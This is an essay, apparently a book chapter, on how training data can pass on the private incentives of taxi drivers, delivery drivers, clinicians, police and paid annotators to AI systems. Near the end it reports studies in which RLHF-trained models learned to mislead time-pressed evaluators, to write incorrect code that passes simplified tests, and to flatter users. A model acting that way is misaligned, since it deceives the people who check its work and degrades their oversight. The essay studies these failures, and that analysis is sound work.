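When a taxi driver pads a trip to raise the fare, later travellers are affected only if a machine learns from that trip. The clearest way to show that a system has inherited its demonstrators' self-interest would be to train two copies, each on people working under a different pay rule, and compare their behaviour. None of the studies in this section did that, and there are few direct tests of inheritance of any kind.

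Most cases therefore rest on indirect evidence. A system has probably inherited the effect of a private incentive if someone has measured that effect in its training records, or in records from the same source, and its training method rewards it for reproducing those records. Inheritance is only suspected if the demonstrators had a motive but nobody has measured its effect on the records.

### A route planner that learned from taxi drivers

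In *Navigate Like a Cabbie*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) used the Pittsburgh taxi data described earlier to build a model for navigation devices. The 25 drivers had between one month and 40 years of experience, with a median of nine years. The model was meant to recommend the routes an efficient taxi driver would take. Its intended beneficiary was therefore an ordinary motorist, who pays for fuel and collects no fare.

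Besides the road and turn features described earlier, each of the more than 300,000 road segments has its own feature, to capture whatever else makes that street attractive or unattractive. Traffic reports, updated every 15 minutes, add accidents, congestion and closures. No feature records the fare or whether a passenger was in the cab. In a survey about what influenced their routes, the drivers rated accidents highest, at 4.50 on a five-point scale, followed by construction, time of day, sporting events and weather. They did not report fares as an influence, though a driver who padded fares would have had little reason to admit it.

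The researchers split the GPS traces into trips wherever a cab stood still for long enough, and noted that a quick drop-off can look like a long red light. The traces don't record when a passenger was aboard, so the trips probably include some that the driver made alone. A driver gains nothing from a detour in an empty cab, so these trips would lower the share of any padded routes in the data.

In the companion paper, Ziebart and colleagues report discarding about 30% of the trips because they were too short, too noisy or "too cyclic". Removing cyclic trips excludes cabs that circle the block, which is also the crudest way to run up a meter, but it does not exclude a trip that is two miles longer because it takes the expressway.

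The training algorithm also limits how padding could appear in the model. At each step it multiplies every cost weight by a positive number, so a weight can never change sign. If the weights start out positive, every mile keeps a positive cost, and the model cannot learn a preference for distance itself, as the learner in the worked example did. It can still recommend a popular detour by assigning those roads low costs relative to the direct ones.

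The model predicted 93.2% of the drivers' turns correctly, compared with 86.2% for the best simpler model. Its predicted routes shared 82.6% of their distance with the routes the drivers took, while the estimated fastest routes shared 72.5%. Ziebart and colleagues tested predictions because, they wrote, the quality of a recommended route is difficult to assess. The ten-point lead over the fastest route may therefore come from the drivers' knowledge of traffic and awkward junctions, from profitable detours, or from both. New York drivers demonstrably took longer routes when the meter was running, but nobody measured how much the Pittsburgh drivers padded their trips, so it is only a suspicion that the model learned padding from them.

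Later work on taxi data had similar gaps. *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) started from more than 1.7 million trips by 442 taxis in Porto, and also removed cyclic paths. Its filters left 19,359 trips, about 1% of the total. Its purpose was to forecast what drivers do, so a driver's own reward was the right thing to learn. That reward was also the right thing to learn for *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Ranked Experts* (2019), whose purpose was to advise drivers based on how other taxi drivers in Hangzhou look for passengers.

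### Motorists who drive for themselves

People who earn no fare also take longer routes. *Navigate Like a Cabbie* cites earlier research in which 102 drivers took the route that a commercial planner rated fastest on only 35% of 2,517 trips. Ziebart and colleagues also surveyed 21 students who drove regularly in Pittsburgh. For the journey the students knew best, no more than eight chose any one of the seven routes offered. Fourteen said they liked longer routes without stops, and four disliked them. A learner that treated every departure from the shortest route as an attempt to raise the fare would therefore misjudge many honest drivers.

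A motorist who takes a longer route loses time and fuel, so they have almost no private incentive that conflicts with the interests of a similar motorist. In *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, Barnes and colleagues (2023) trained a model on trips by people who used the app for navigation, and reported that it improved route quality by 16% to 24%. They too measured quality by agreement with the routes people took, but agreement is better evidence of good service when the people who chose the routes also had to drive them for their own purposes. The evidence is still imperfect, because some users drive for a living and others may have followed the app's earlier advice.

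A direct test could be to train one copy of a model on taxi trips and another on private trips between the same places. A difference in their routes alone would not prove that the taxi model had inherited the drivers' incentives, since taxi drivers also know the city better. If the model recommended longer routes after training on metered taxi trips but not after training on flat-fare ones, the fare structure would be the most likely reason.

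### How Amazon learned from its delivery drivers

Delivery drivers do not charge metered fares, but they also often deviate from the routes that Amazon's software computes, as Wu, Song and colleagues (2022) note in *Learning from Drivers to Tackle the Amazon Last Mile Routing Research Challenge*. Wu and colleagues, who worked at Amazon Web Services, explain that planning software minimises things like time and distance, while drivers prefer familiar routes and react to road conditions. In March 2021, Amazon and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) invited researchers to build models that would order the stops on a new route as an experienced driver would.

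*2021 Amazon Last Mile Routing Research Challenge* (Merchán, Arora and colleagues, 2022) describes a dataset of 6,112 training routes and 3,072 evaluation routes that Amazon drivers drove in 2018 in five metropolitan areas of the United States. The average training route had 148 stops and took 8.1 hours, with 3.6 hours spent driving between stops and 4.5 serving customers. The data have no field for the driver's identity or pay.

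Amazon commissioned the models and would benefit from them, as would its customers. The organisers also hoped for safer routes and more satisfied drivers, so the drivers were intended beneficiaries too. Unlike a padded taxi fare, then, a stop order that spares the driver some trouble is a failure only when it harms Amazon or its customers more than it helps the driver.

Amazon labelled each training route as high, medium or low quality, and the evaluation routes were all of high quality. Merchán and colleagues, most of whom worked at Amazon, describe basing the labels on delivery defects and other measures of productivity, customer satisfaction and driver experience. Their account does not support the statement by Shao and Cheng (2023), in *Preference-Aware Delivery Planning for Last-Mile Logistics*, that drivers gave the ratings. The labels therefore provide some outside check on the drivers'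 choices, although they partly measure how well the route suited the driver. Excluding the low-quality routes would remove only 102 from the training set.

The competition scored each entry by its likeness to the driver's route:

score = sequence deviation × average time gap per edit

The time gap reflects how far apart, in normalised travel time, the two routes are for each change needed to turn one into the other. The sequence deviation is

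2 / (n(n − 1)) × sum of (|aᵢ − aᵢ₋₁| − 1)

where n is the number of stops and aᵢ is the position in the driver's route of the i-th stop in the predicted one. If the driver visited A, B, C, D and the model predicts A, C, B, D, the positions are 1, 3, 2, 4. The gaps between neighbours are 2, 1 and 2, so the sum is 2 and the deviation is 2/12 × 2, or 0.33. A perfect copy scores zero. A route in exactly the reverse order also scores about zero, because stops that were neighbours remain neighbours.

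A model gets no credit for finding a faster route than the driver's, and it would lose points for correcting a detour that the driver took for a private reason.

### Where the extra driving time comes from

*Amazon Zone Sticker*, by the winning team, JPT Optimization, measures how much faster the routes could have been. It compares four ways of ordering the stops on 1,107 high-quality training routes on which the drivers had delivered every package. It uses Amazon's estimates of the time between stops and an exact solver, which proves that no shorter tour exists.

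| Order of stops | Average driving time, in minutes | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest possible | 180.9 | 0.0703 |
| Fastest that finishes each zone before the next | 187.3 | 0.0487 |
| Same, with zones in the driver's order | 195.4 | 0.0051 |
| The driver's own | 204.2 | 0 |

The drivers' routes took about 23 minutes (13%) longer than the fastest ones. About 6 of those minutes came from finishing one zone before starting another, 8 from the order of the zones, and 9 from the order of stops within them.

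Amazon defines the zones, which are groups of stops. JPT Optimization found photographs of loading sheets and vans which suggest that each bag in the van holds the packages for one zone. Finishing one zone before starting the next lets a driver fold up the empty bag and find the next package more easily. The habit suits the driver, but it follows from how Amazon's warehouse packs the van. Similar patterns in the loading sheets suggest that the warehouse may also influence the order of the zones.

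The winners turned these patterns into penalties for a conventional route optimiser. Their final score was 0.0248, compared with 0.0374 for the method of Wu and colleagues, which learned the order of zones from past routes. Zattoni Scroccaro, van Beek and colleagues (2023), in *Inverse Optimization for Routing Problems*, later reached 0.0302 by learning the cost of moving between zones. They note that entries using inverse reinforcement learning performed poorly, partly because a route with so many stops has an enormous number of possible situations.

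The work has continued into 2026, still with the routes from 2018. Holani, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *An inverse mixed-integer optimization framework for learning interpretable models*, published in August, learned rules as well as costs:

cost of going from zone i to zone j = learned cost − rewards for staying within a cluster

The clusters are based on the zone codes. For a code such as P-12.3C, the best small clusters group zones that share the P, the 12 and the C, and the best large ones group zones that share the P and the 12. A model based on distance alone scored 0.0632. Adding the two cluster rules improved the score to 0.0573, and also learning the costs improved it to 0.0533. Those scores are worse than the winners', but the model's rules are easy to read.

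Holani and colleagues also counted how often each route moved from one large cluster to another. Without the rules, the predicted routes did so 24% to 32% more often than the drivers' routes. With the rules, they came within 4% of the drivers' number. This shows directly that a trained policy can learn a professional habit, but not that the habit is self-interested, because a reward for staying within a cluster is consistent both with drivers saving effort and with a company packing its vans by zone.

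Another of their experiments shows that leaving out a rule people follow can distort the weights a model gives to their goals. In invented data, a planner maximised total return but never made more than five products at any factory. A model that included such limits gave total return a weight of 48.8 and two irrelevant goals a weight of 1 each. A model without the limits gave all three the same weight. A route model that omits a driver's private reasons could similarly give the wrong weights to the reasons it does include.

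### Local knowledge or the driver's convenience

The drivers' extra 23 minutes of driving may be worthwhile. Zattoni Scroccaro and colleagues suggest that expert drivers take account of parking spots, petrol stations, narrow streets and slow traffic, which are hard to build into planning software. *Generating Practical Last-Mile Delivery Routes Using a Data-Informed Insertion Heuristic* adds that recipients may not be available when the plan expects them. The "fastest possible" route is fastest only in driving time, and drivers spend more than half of their working day at the stops. With 148 stops, saving about nine seconds at each would make up for the extra driving, and better parking and tidier bags could plausibly save that much.

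The same deviations could also benefit the driver at Amazon's expense. A driver might stick to familiar streets, put off a building with many stairs or pass a favourite lunch place at noon. Shao and Cheng warn that deviations can use more fuel, delay deliveries and disrupt the order in which the warehouse packed the van. Mesa, Montoya and colleagues (2024), in *A Bi-Objective Approach to Last-Mile Delivery Routing Considering Driver Preferences*, treat the driver's preferences and the company's costs as separate goals that can conflict. On one Amazon route, the fastest order they found took 172 minutes of driving and the historical order took 177. A compromise took 174.5 minutes and resembled the historical order more closely than the fastest one did. This approach shows a company how much driving time it adds by keeping routes closer to past ones, but the company still has to decide how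 much extra time to accept.

Mesa and colleagues describe the 177-minute route in their text as the one an Amazon driver performed, but attribute it to Amazon's planners in a caption. The data are not enough to tell which is right, because they include the order in which drivers visited the stops but not the order Amazon had planned. Some of what looks like a driver's preference may be the driver following the plan.

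In a student project at MIT, Li and Phillips compared the planned and actual order of stops on 55,525 delivery routes of a soft drink company. Crews departed from the plan on 80% of routes in the United States and 46% in Mexico. When they did, the new order was 1.7% longer in the United States and 12.1% longer in Mexico. Li and Phillips concluded that the deviations add no economic value. This conclusion goes further than their evidence, because they measured length in straight lines between stops. By that measure, a crew that drove farther to reach a shop before its lunchtime queue would have made the route worse.

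To separate knowledge from convenience, Amazon would have to add three things to its data. The planned order of stops would show which choices the drivers made themselves. The actual time at each stop would show whether a longer drive saved time elsewhere, whereas the published data contain only the time Amazon expected each package to take. An anonymous code for each driver would show whether different drivers make the same change at the same place, perhaps because a street is hard to park on, or whether one driver makes the same kind of change in different places. Neither pattern would be conclusive, since all drivers may dislike the same staircase and one driver may know a shortcut that nobody else has found.

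Comparing drivers on different pay schemes would also help explain why they deviate from the plan. Drivers paid a fixed sum per route gain by finishing early, while hourly drivers do not. A deviation that appears only under hourly pay probably wastes time. One that appears under both may save time or only effort, so Amazon would also need to compare the results. The best test would be for Amazon to randomly assign some drivers to follow the plan and leave others free to deviate, then compare total working time, accidents and failed deliveries.

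Even these results may need checking, because drivers report some of them. *Don't Fake It If You Can't Make It* (2026), a study of misconduct among delivery drivers, estimated that fake remarks drivers entered about their deliveries reduced the next day's successful deliveries by 1.6%, as drivers shifted effort to hiding what they had done. Cash-on-delivery parcels made the misconduct more likely. If drivers falsify the reasons for failed deliveries, a company that selects training routes by their delivery records will select some of the wrong ones. There is no evidence that this happened in Amazon's data, so it is only a suspicion that Amazon's drivers passed on self-interest rather than habits.

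### Treatment policies and health-risk scores

A system that copies doctors' decisions would probably also copy the effect of their pay. For example, a perfect imitator of the Chinese medical students who earned more for prescribing a second medicine would overtreat more than twice as often as an imitator of those on flat pay. These imitators are hypothetical, although the students' behaviour was measured. There is much less evidence about the treatment policies that researchers have trained on hospital records.

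*The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis in intensive care* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2018) describes a system that learned doses of intravenous fluids and of drugs that raise blood pressure from the records of American patients. The system received a reward when patients survived and a penalty when they died, with no reward for copying the clinicians. This gives it some protection from the clinicians' private incentives, because it should learn to avoid a profitable treatment if that treatment killed patients.

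This protection is incomplete because the system can't evaluate a dose that the clinicians hardly ever gave, and a useless but harmless treatment isn't penalized when only survival is scored. Sicker patients also receive more treatment, which can make the treatment look harmful. That distortion would arise even if every clinician were salaried. The study did not compare clinicians under different pay schemes, so it is only suspected that the system inherited any effect of fees.

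*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) found a large bias in the health-risk scores that a commercial system used to select patients for extra care. The bias appears to come mainly from what the system was trained to predict, rather than from the incentives of the professionals whose records it used. The system was meant to help the people with the greatest health needs, but its developers had trained it to predict the cost of each patient's care. Black patients had generated about $1,800 less in costs per year than equally sick white patients, so the system scored them as healthier than they were. At the score that led to automatic selection, Black patients had 26% more chronic illnesses than white patients.

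Obermeyer and colleagues attribute the difference in spending to unequal access to care, differences in trust, and differences in how doctors treat Black patients. None of these causes requires a clinician who profits from the result. Because the developers used spending as the target, patients with lower spending appeared to have lower need. The researchers worked with the developer on a target that combined costs with health, which reduced the bias by 84%.

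Clinicians' pay could also distort this score. A doctor who orders unnecessary scans for a fee makes patients more expensive, and a model that predicts costs would give those patients higher risk scores. Researchers could detect this by comparing patients with the same blood pressure and laboratory results whose doctors are paid in different ways. Obermeyer and colleagues used such measurements to compare Black and white patients and found racial bias in the score, but they did not compare ways of paying doctors, so distortion from doctors' pay is only suspected.

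Replacing costs with diagnoses can introduce another private incentive. Private insurers in the American Medicare Advantage programme receive more money for members with more serious recorded illnesses. Geruso and Layton (2020), in *Upcoding*, estimated that the same person's risk score is 6% to 16% higher in these plans than in traditional Medicare, where diagnoses do not affect most payments to doctors. Some of the extra diagnoses may be correct and missed by traditional Medicare. But a model trained to predict diagnoses from the plans' records will probably also learn the effect of the payment rule, since the measured effect is in the records themselves.

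Regulation has so far dealt mainly with discrimination. A 2024 federal rule required American health organisations that receive federal money to make reasonable efforts by May 2025 to identify and reduce discrimination by tools that support decisions about patients. The rule covers differences by characteristics such as race, sex, age and disability, so a tool that recommended too many scans to everybody could satisfy it.

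### Crime predictions and police targets

Police records can reflect the interests of the officers who create them. In *Dirty Data, Bad Predictions*, Richardson, Schultz and Crawford (2019) examined 13 American jurisdictions that had used or developed crime-prediction systems while under investigation or court supervision for unlawful policing. They also describe how performance targets can corrupt police data. Officers may make unjustified arrests to meet a quota, and commanders who have to show falling crime may record serious offences as minor ones or discourage victims from reporting them.

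Residents are the intended beneficiaries of a predictive policing system, but officers have a private incentive to earn good performance reviews. Crime-reduction targets and arrest quotas distort the data in opposite directions. If two districts each have 100 burglaries a year and one commander records 20 of them as lost property to meet a crime-reduction target, a model trained on the reports will rate that district as 20% safer, and the department may send patrols elsewhere. An arrest quota adds minor offences to the data in the places where officers look for easy arrests. More patrols there then lead to more arrests, which enter the next round of training data.

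When police records show evidence of manipulation, a model trained on them is likely to inherit the distortion, because these models score well by predicting what the police will record. However, Richardson and colleagues traced this link through documents and legal findings. They did not retrain a model without the manipulated records to see how its predictions changed, and police departments seldom disclose enough data for outsiders to try.

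*To predict and serve?* (Lum and Isaac, 2016) is the closest thing to a direct test, though it concerns a different cause of bias. The paper applied a published crime-prediction algorithm to drug offences that police had recorded in Oakland, California. In the simulation, the algorithm would have directed police at Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although survey data suggested that the two groups used drugs at similar rates. A model can therefore reproduce a bias in police records, but that bias could come from where the department sends its patrols. Officers with no arrest targets would produce the same pattern if they patrolled the same streets. To isolate the effect of arrest targets, researchers could train one model on records from before a department abolished a quota and another on records from afterwards, while accounting for changes in patrols and crime.

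Some of these systems are no longer in use. In 2019, Chicago stopped scoring individuals for their risk of involvement in gun violence, and in 2020 the Los Angeles police stopped using PredPol, which forecast where crime would occur. Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned systems that predict, solely from profiling or personality traits, whether a person will commit a crime. The ban generally does not cover forecasts of where crime will occur, which depend heavily on the records that performance targets can distort.

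## What industry records show about annotators' shortcuts

Unlike drivers, doctors and police officers, who leave records while doing another job, annotators are paid to produce training data. The rules that set their pay therefore directly affect the data a model learns from. A vendor usually sets those rules, not the company that builds the model. The Dutch research centre SOMO counted almost 500 companies that collect or label data for AI, according to Tech Policy Press. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia together use at least 30 intermediaries, some of which have their own suppliers. GlobalLogic, a Hitachi subsidiary that provides raters for Google's products, employs some raters directly and gets others through at least seven staffing firms, according to Communications Workers of America's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*.

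The vendors compete for contracts and can do so by working faster. One rater told the union that a manager had warned staff, "You better get your times down or you won't have a job", because the vendor had not yet won the project. A client can measure speed with a timer but can check accuracy only by having someone redo the work.

Much of what outsiders know about these arrangements comes from workers. The union's 2025 study used a survey of 160 US data workers and 15 interviews. People who answer a union's survey may be unhappier than their colleagues, so the survey's percentages are a rough guide. The study's descriptions of how pay works are more useful, because they show what a worker would gain from taking shortcuts.

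### What each payment rule rewards

Pay per task rewards volume, because a worker who skims earns more per hour than one who reads, unless somebody catches the mistakes. CBS News reported that Remotasks, a platform owned by the data company Scale AI, paid workers in Kenya per task. For written work, the quickest shortcut is to reuse an old answer or paste in one from a chatbot.

Hourly pay removes this temptation only if workers are paid for all the time they work. In the union's survey, 69% of workers had to meet an "average estimated time" for each task, and more than half of those felt that it was often too short for accurate work. A rater at the vendor Telus described getting no pay beyond the estimate. If a video has an estimate of five minutes and the rater spends ten, the rater is paid for five. At $14 an hour, a wage that two Telus workers reported, the rater earns $1.17 for the video,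 or $7 an hour. The rater added that the video might be three hours long. Under this rule, an hourly wage is in effect a price per task, which rewards raters for judging the video by its first few minutes.

A former worker at Outlier, another Scale AI platform, told Communications Workers of America that on some projects a task expired at the end of its time limit and the worker was paid nothing. Under that rule, a careful annotator who is still checking an answer at minute 59 of 60 earns more by submitting a guess than by finishing the check late. Another project gave workers two hours to make a chatbot misbehave and paid them nothing if it did not. Those workers had a financial reason to call a borderline answer a failure, which could fill a safety dataset with acceptable answers labeled as failures. The former worker complained of the pressure but did not report that anyone had faked a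 result.

Threats of dismissal work differently, because the worker has to guess what the vendor is measuring. Only 14% of the workers surveyed found their performance metrics completely clear. Almost a third had been suspended, usually without pay. One former Outlier worker lost access for three months for violating unspecified guidelines, until a manager intervened. When workers don't know why the system flags people, the safest course is to look ordinary by finishing in about the average time and choosing the answer other raters will probably choose.

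Quotas can be too high for annotators to work carefully. The Decoder describes Kenyan teams working for Chinese AI companies through WhatsApp groups, where supervisors post daily rankings and may fire a whole team for missing its quota. The regular workload rises to 26,000 videos per person each day, which leaves 1.7 seconds per video even in a twelve-hour day.

Time limits also change who produces the data. If half of a vendor's annotators take ten minutes over a task, the other half take five, and all of them work the same hours, the hurried half supplies two thirds of the labels. Similarly, the New York taxi drivers who took the longest detours supplied more than their share of trips. Skipping adds to this effect. More than 60% of the workers the union surveyed at least occasionally skip difficult tasks or pass them on because the estimated time is too short. Those tasks eventually go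 to someone else, who may be more willing to guess.

### Spam in Scale AI's work for Google

The most detailed evidence of outright cheating comes from internal Scale AI documents that Inc. magazine reported on in 2025 and Landymore summarises in *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into*. They cover Bulba Experts, a programme that was meant to employ specialists and helped train Google's AI systems between March 2023 and April 2024. The documents include complaints about contributors "writing gibberish, writing incorrect information, GPT-generated thought processes".

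Former contractors told Inc. that Scale paid for much of this work because it could not catch everyone, and that some of those it did catch came back through a VPN, which hides a user's location. A former manager who reviewed and approved contributions said nobody verified the degrees clients had asked for. The manager also recalled another department assigning 800 spammers to the team at once. Unlike annotators who try to steer a model, these contributors had no stake in what Google's systems learned.

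Scale replied that the story was full of inaccuracies, and that the documents showed safeguards that detected and removed spam before customers received anything. The two accounts are partly compatible. Scale's memos about spam show that it was looking for it, and the fact that Scale paid for a bad answer doesn't prove that the answer went to Google. But Scale's reply doesn't establish that its filters caught most of the spam, and the published extracts aren't enough to calculate what share of the work was bad.

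Some of Scale's methods were crude. Its memos called for refusing or removing contributors from whole countries, including Egypt, Kenya, Pakistan and Venezuela, and supervisors were to run suspicious entries through ZeroGPT, a tool meant to detect ChatGPT's writing. Business Insider later found that Scale had left project files open to anyone with the link. TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files* reports that they included spreadsheets marking some contractors as "cheating" or "low quality" and others as "mistakenly banned". By Scale's own reckoning, at least, its filters let some bad contractors through and wrongly banned others.

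Gibberish is probably the least dangerous kind of spam in the documents, since a reviewer can spot it in seconds. It takes an expert to detect a plausible wrong answer about chemistry, and the programme seems to have lacked experts.

### Accounts for sale

Bans on certain countries and differences in pay both give people a reason to work under someone else's name. Outlier sets its rates by country, which makes an American or Spanish account valuable to a worker in Nairobi. For AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers*, two reporters joined the trade in accounts under false names. A man with a Kenyan phone number offered to open an account using one reporter's Spanish identity papers, and claimed to prepare ten false accounts a day. Buyers hide their location with a residential proxy, which makes their connection appear to come from a private home in the right country.

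Other account holders keep the account and hire a "tasker" to do the work. One of the reporters advertised 40% of the earnings and heard from six Kenyans, one of whom said a Canadian account holder paid 50%. On an account that earns $35 an hour, the rate one seller quoted, a 40% share gives the tasker $14 and leaves the account holder $21 without doing any of the tasks. Parts of the market are fraudulent. The seller who quoted the $35 rate took $100 from the reporter, asked for $50 more and never handed over an account.

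The size of the trade is uncertain. Briefly's *AI training is booming*, drawing on Business Insider, mentions at least 100 Facebook groups, about 40 of which Facebook removed, but many of the offers may be scams. Outlier told AlgorithmWatch that it verifies every contributor's identity and investigates suspicious accounts. One team leader's complaint that Outlier had blocked 40 of his accounts partly supports this. In October 2026, however, the privacy group noyb filed five complaints against Scale in Europe over its tracking and identity checks on Outlier. According to noyb's *AI training platform Outlier illegally surveils European platform workers*, Outlier has more than 900,000 freelancers. Scale called the allegations unfounded and told Reuters that its tools serve purposes such as identity verification and fraud prevention, according to EconoTimes' *noyb Files Five EU Privacy Complaints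 Over Scale AI's Outlier Platform*.

Borrowed accounts don't necessarily produce bad labels. The tasker with the Canadian account explained that poor work gets accounts suspended, so anyone who has paid for an account has a reason to do passable work. The more certain harm is that clients are misled about their data. A company that orders judgements of Italian answers from Italians may receive them from Kenyans. A company that takes the majority of three labels per item assumes that three people looked at each item, but one team may control all three accounts, so a single careless reading can appear unanimous.

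### Google's raters and the clock

Google's raters have complained about time pressure since at least 2023. For *Google's Bard A.I. chatbot is being trained by contractors*, Alba (2023) interviewed six contract workers and saw instructions with deadlines as short as three minutes for auditing an answer. Ed Stackhouse, who worked for the vendor Appen, told Congress that the pace could make Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, "faulty" and "dangerous". He also said that an automated system flagged raters for taking too long. Google disputed this and said Appen handled performance reviews.

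Two years later, workers made much the same complaints. Casilli (2025), in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing*, reposted an investigation by Varsha Bansal, who spoke to ten current and former GlobalLogic workers. One rater's time for each task fell from 30 minutes to 15 within about six months, although she had to read, check and rate some 500 words per response. Rebecca Jackson-Artis was first told that quality mattered more than quantity, but supervisors soon asked why she was taking an hour over a task, and after two months one told her to "just get the numbers done". Her work included entering details of chemotherapy for bladder cancer, a subject in which she had no expertise.

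Jackson-Artis wanted to take more time to get the answer right, but this conflicted with her incentive to keep her job, which came from her supervisors' targets. That is still a private incentive in the sense used for the taxi driver, but calling the result laziness would be misleading.

GlobalLogic also checked individual raters by having several people rate the same item and meet to settle any disagreement. One worker told Bansal that the more domineering rater bullied the other into changing the rating. Suppose two raters work independently on a choice between two answers, and each is right 80% of the time. Before meeting, they agree on 68% of items. If one always gives way in the meeting, agreement rises to 100% but accuracy stays at 80%, so a higher agreement rate would not show that the ratings had improved.

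Google has responded that the vendors, as employers, are responsible for working conditions, and that it audits them against a code of conduct (Business Standard, 2025). It also said in 2023 and 2025 that ratings do not "directly" affect its models. In the 2025 statement, it described the ratings as one of many aggregated measures of how well its systems work.

If that is right, hurried ratings are not training labels in the usual sense, but they can still influence the product. A company may use them to choose which of two chatbot versions to release, and if hurried raters prefer the more confident version, the company is more likely to release it. Jackson-Artis's account of entering information into a model also suggests that some raters' work went beyond measurement, though she didn't know how Google used the information.

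### Annotators who ask a chatbot

Contributors who pasted in ChatGPT's reasoning were using a shortcut that academics have measured on other platforms. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online market for small tasks, to summarise abstracts. They recorded keystrokes to see whether workers typed or pasted their summaries, and trained a classifier to recognise synthetic text. They estimated that 33% to 46% of the workers had used a language model. Summaries are easy to hand to a chatbot, and Veselovsky and colleagues warned that the figures might differ for other tasks.

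*Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023) estimated that about 30% of workers used language models on a summarisation task when given no instructions about them. Asking workers not to use them and disabling copy and paste cut this by about half. Zhang, Xu and Alvero (2025), in *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses*, found that 34% of participants on the research platform Prolific said they had used a language model to help answer open-ended survey questions. Some users would not admit it, so the true share may be higher. None of these figures covers the professional annotators at Scale or GlobalLogic, who face different checks and have more to lose.

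This shortcut helps a principal who needs one good summary, but harms one who needs to capture how a thousand different people write. The 2023 prevention study found that language models wrote high-quality summaries, and that summaries from workers asked not to use the models contained fewer of the essential keywords. But the machine-written summaries were also similar to one another, so a collection of them has much less variety than the principal wanted.

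AI companies often train on text from stronger models on purpose, as Lambert's book describes, so machine-written answers are not necessarily contamination. In this case, though, the company pays expert rates for text it could have generated for almost nothing, and believes that a human has checked it. The loss could be greater with comparisons, because an annotator who asks a chatbot which answer is better passes on the chatbot's preferences under a human label. A reward model built to correct those preferences would then learn them instead. The studies above measured written answers, so they don't estimate how often this happens with comparisons.

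### How a shortcut becomes a reward

If the software shuffles the answers, always clicking the left-hand one does no more harm than the coin flips described earlier. But a shortcut that depends on the answer itself can reverse a learned preference. An invented example shows how many hurried labels it takes to do so.

Careful annotators choose the correct answer over a wrong one 80% of the time, whatever its length, while hurried annotators always choose the longer answer. The reward model fits two numbers, one for being correct and one for being longer by the amount typical of these pairs. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the log-odds that the correct answer wins equal the sum of these numbers when it is longer, and the correctness number minus the length number when it is shorter.

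| Hurried share of labels | Correct answer wins when longer | Correct answer wins when shorter | Learned value of being correct | Learned value of being longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80% | 80% | 1.39 | 0 |
| 10% | 82% | 72% | 1.23 | 0.29 |
| 25% | 85% | 60% | 1.07 | 0.66 |
| 50% | 90% | 40% | 0.90 | 1.30 |

Once more than 37.5% of the labels are hurried, the model ranks a long wrong answer above a short correct one. Collecting more labels of the same kind only increases the model's confidence in that ranking.

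Smaller shares of hurried labels are not safe either, because training then searches for answers with a high reward. With 10% hurried labels, correctness is still worth about four times as much as the typical difference in length. But a chatbot can make an answer longer more easily than it can make it correct. If the reward keeps rising in proportion to length, a wrong answer that is longer by five times the typical difference gains 1.43 from its length, more than the 1.23 it loses by being wrong. With real reward models, the reward may not keep rising that far, and companies limit how far training can move a model from its starting point.

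A model trained to imitate wrong written answers learns to state some of the false facts in them, even if the annotators made them up at random. The distinction between harmless and harmful shortcuts therefore does not apply to written answers.

### Confidence, length and agreement

Two studies confirmed that human ratings contain biases of this sort. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, found that crowd workers checking answers for errors were less likely to notice factual errors when the answer sounded confident. They also found preliminary evidence that training on human feedback makes models more assertive. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found that in existing preference data, agreement with the user's views was one of the best predictors of which answer people preferred.

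In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Goyal and colleagues (2023) examined trained models and found that, on three sets of preference data, much of the reward a model gained through RLHF came from writing longer answers. Training with a reward that measured only length reproduced most of RLHF's improvement over imitation learning.

A year later, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) ran the experiment closest to the raters' complaints about time. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, they gave people three to ten minutes to decide whether an answer was correct, using answers from models before and after RLHF. The models answered questions about long passages and solved programming problems. RLHF made them better at convincing the evaluators but no better at the tasks. The share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted as correct rose by 24 percentage points on the reading questions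 and by 18 on the programs.

Those evaluators did not train the model. On the programming task, the reward came from simplified automatic tests, a stand-in for a reviewer who checks only the obvious cases, and the model learned to write incorrect code that passed them. The experiment therefore shows what a model learns from shallow checks, and that people short of time miss the resulting errors. It doesn't show that the evaluators wanted to save effort. As far as anyone can tell, they were trying to get the answers right.

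A more recent case suggests that a model's bad habits don't always come from its annotators' shortcuts. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that flattered its users. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this had probably weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding flattery in check. These users were neither paid nor timed, so they didn't have an annotator's reasons to rush. People like agreement for its own sake, so an agreeable chatbot is poor evidence that its annotators were cutting corners.

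Reward models can also exaggerate a bias that is faint or absent in human judgement. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tested five features of answers: length, list-like structure, jargon, flattery and vagueness. On average, these features had a slightly negative correlation with human preferences (−0.12) but a positive one with a strong reward model's preferences (+0.36). *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benade and Procaccia, 2026) analysed what happens when a model is then trained for reward. If agreeable answers earn a slightly higher reward on average than other answers, training makes them more common, so a small gap in the data can lead to a noticeable change in the model's behaviour.

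### From the leaked documents to the finished model

Unlike these experiments, the Scale documents cover only the start of the process. They show that contributors submitted spam, and former contractors say that Scale paid for some of it. Scale's review, any review by Google, and decisions about which data to use and how all came between those submissions and Google's models. Landymore wondered whether the spam might help explain the poor quality of AI Overviews, Google's machine-written search summaries, but gave no evidence of a connection. Reporters traced the best-known error, advice to put glue on pizza, to an old joke on Reddit, which is a simpler explanation than spam.

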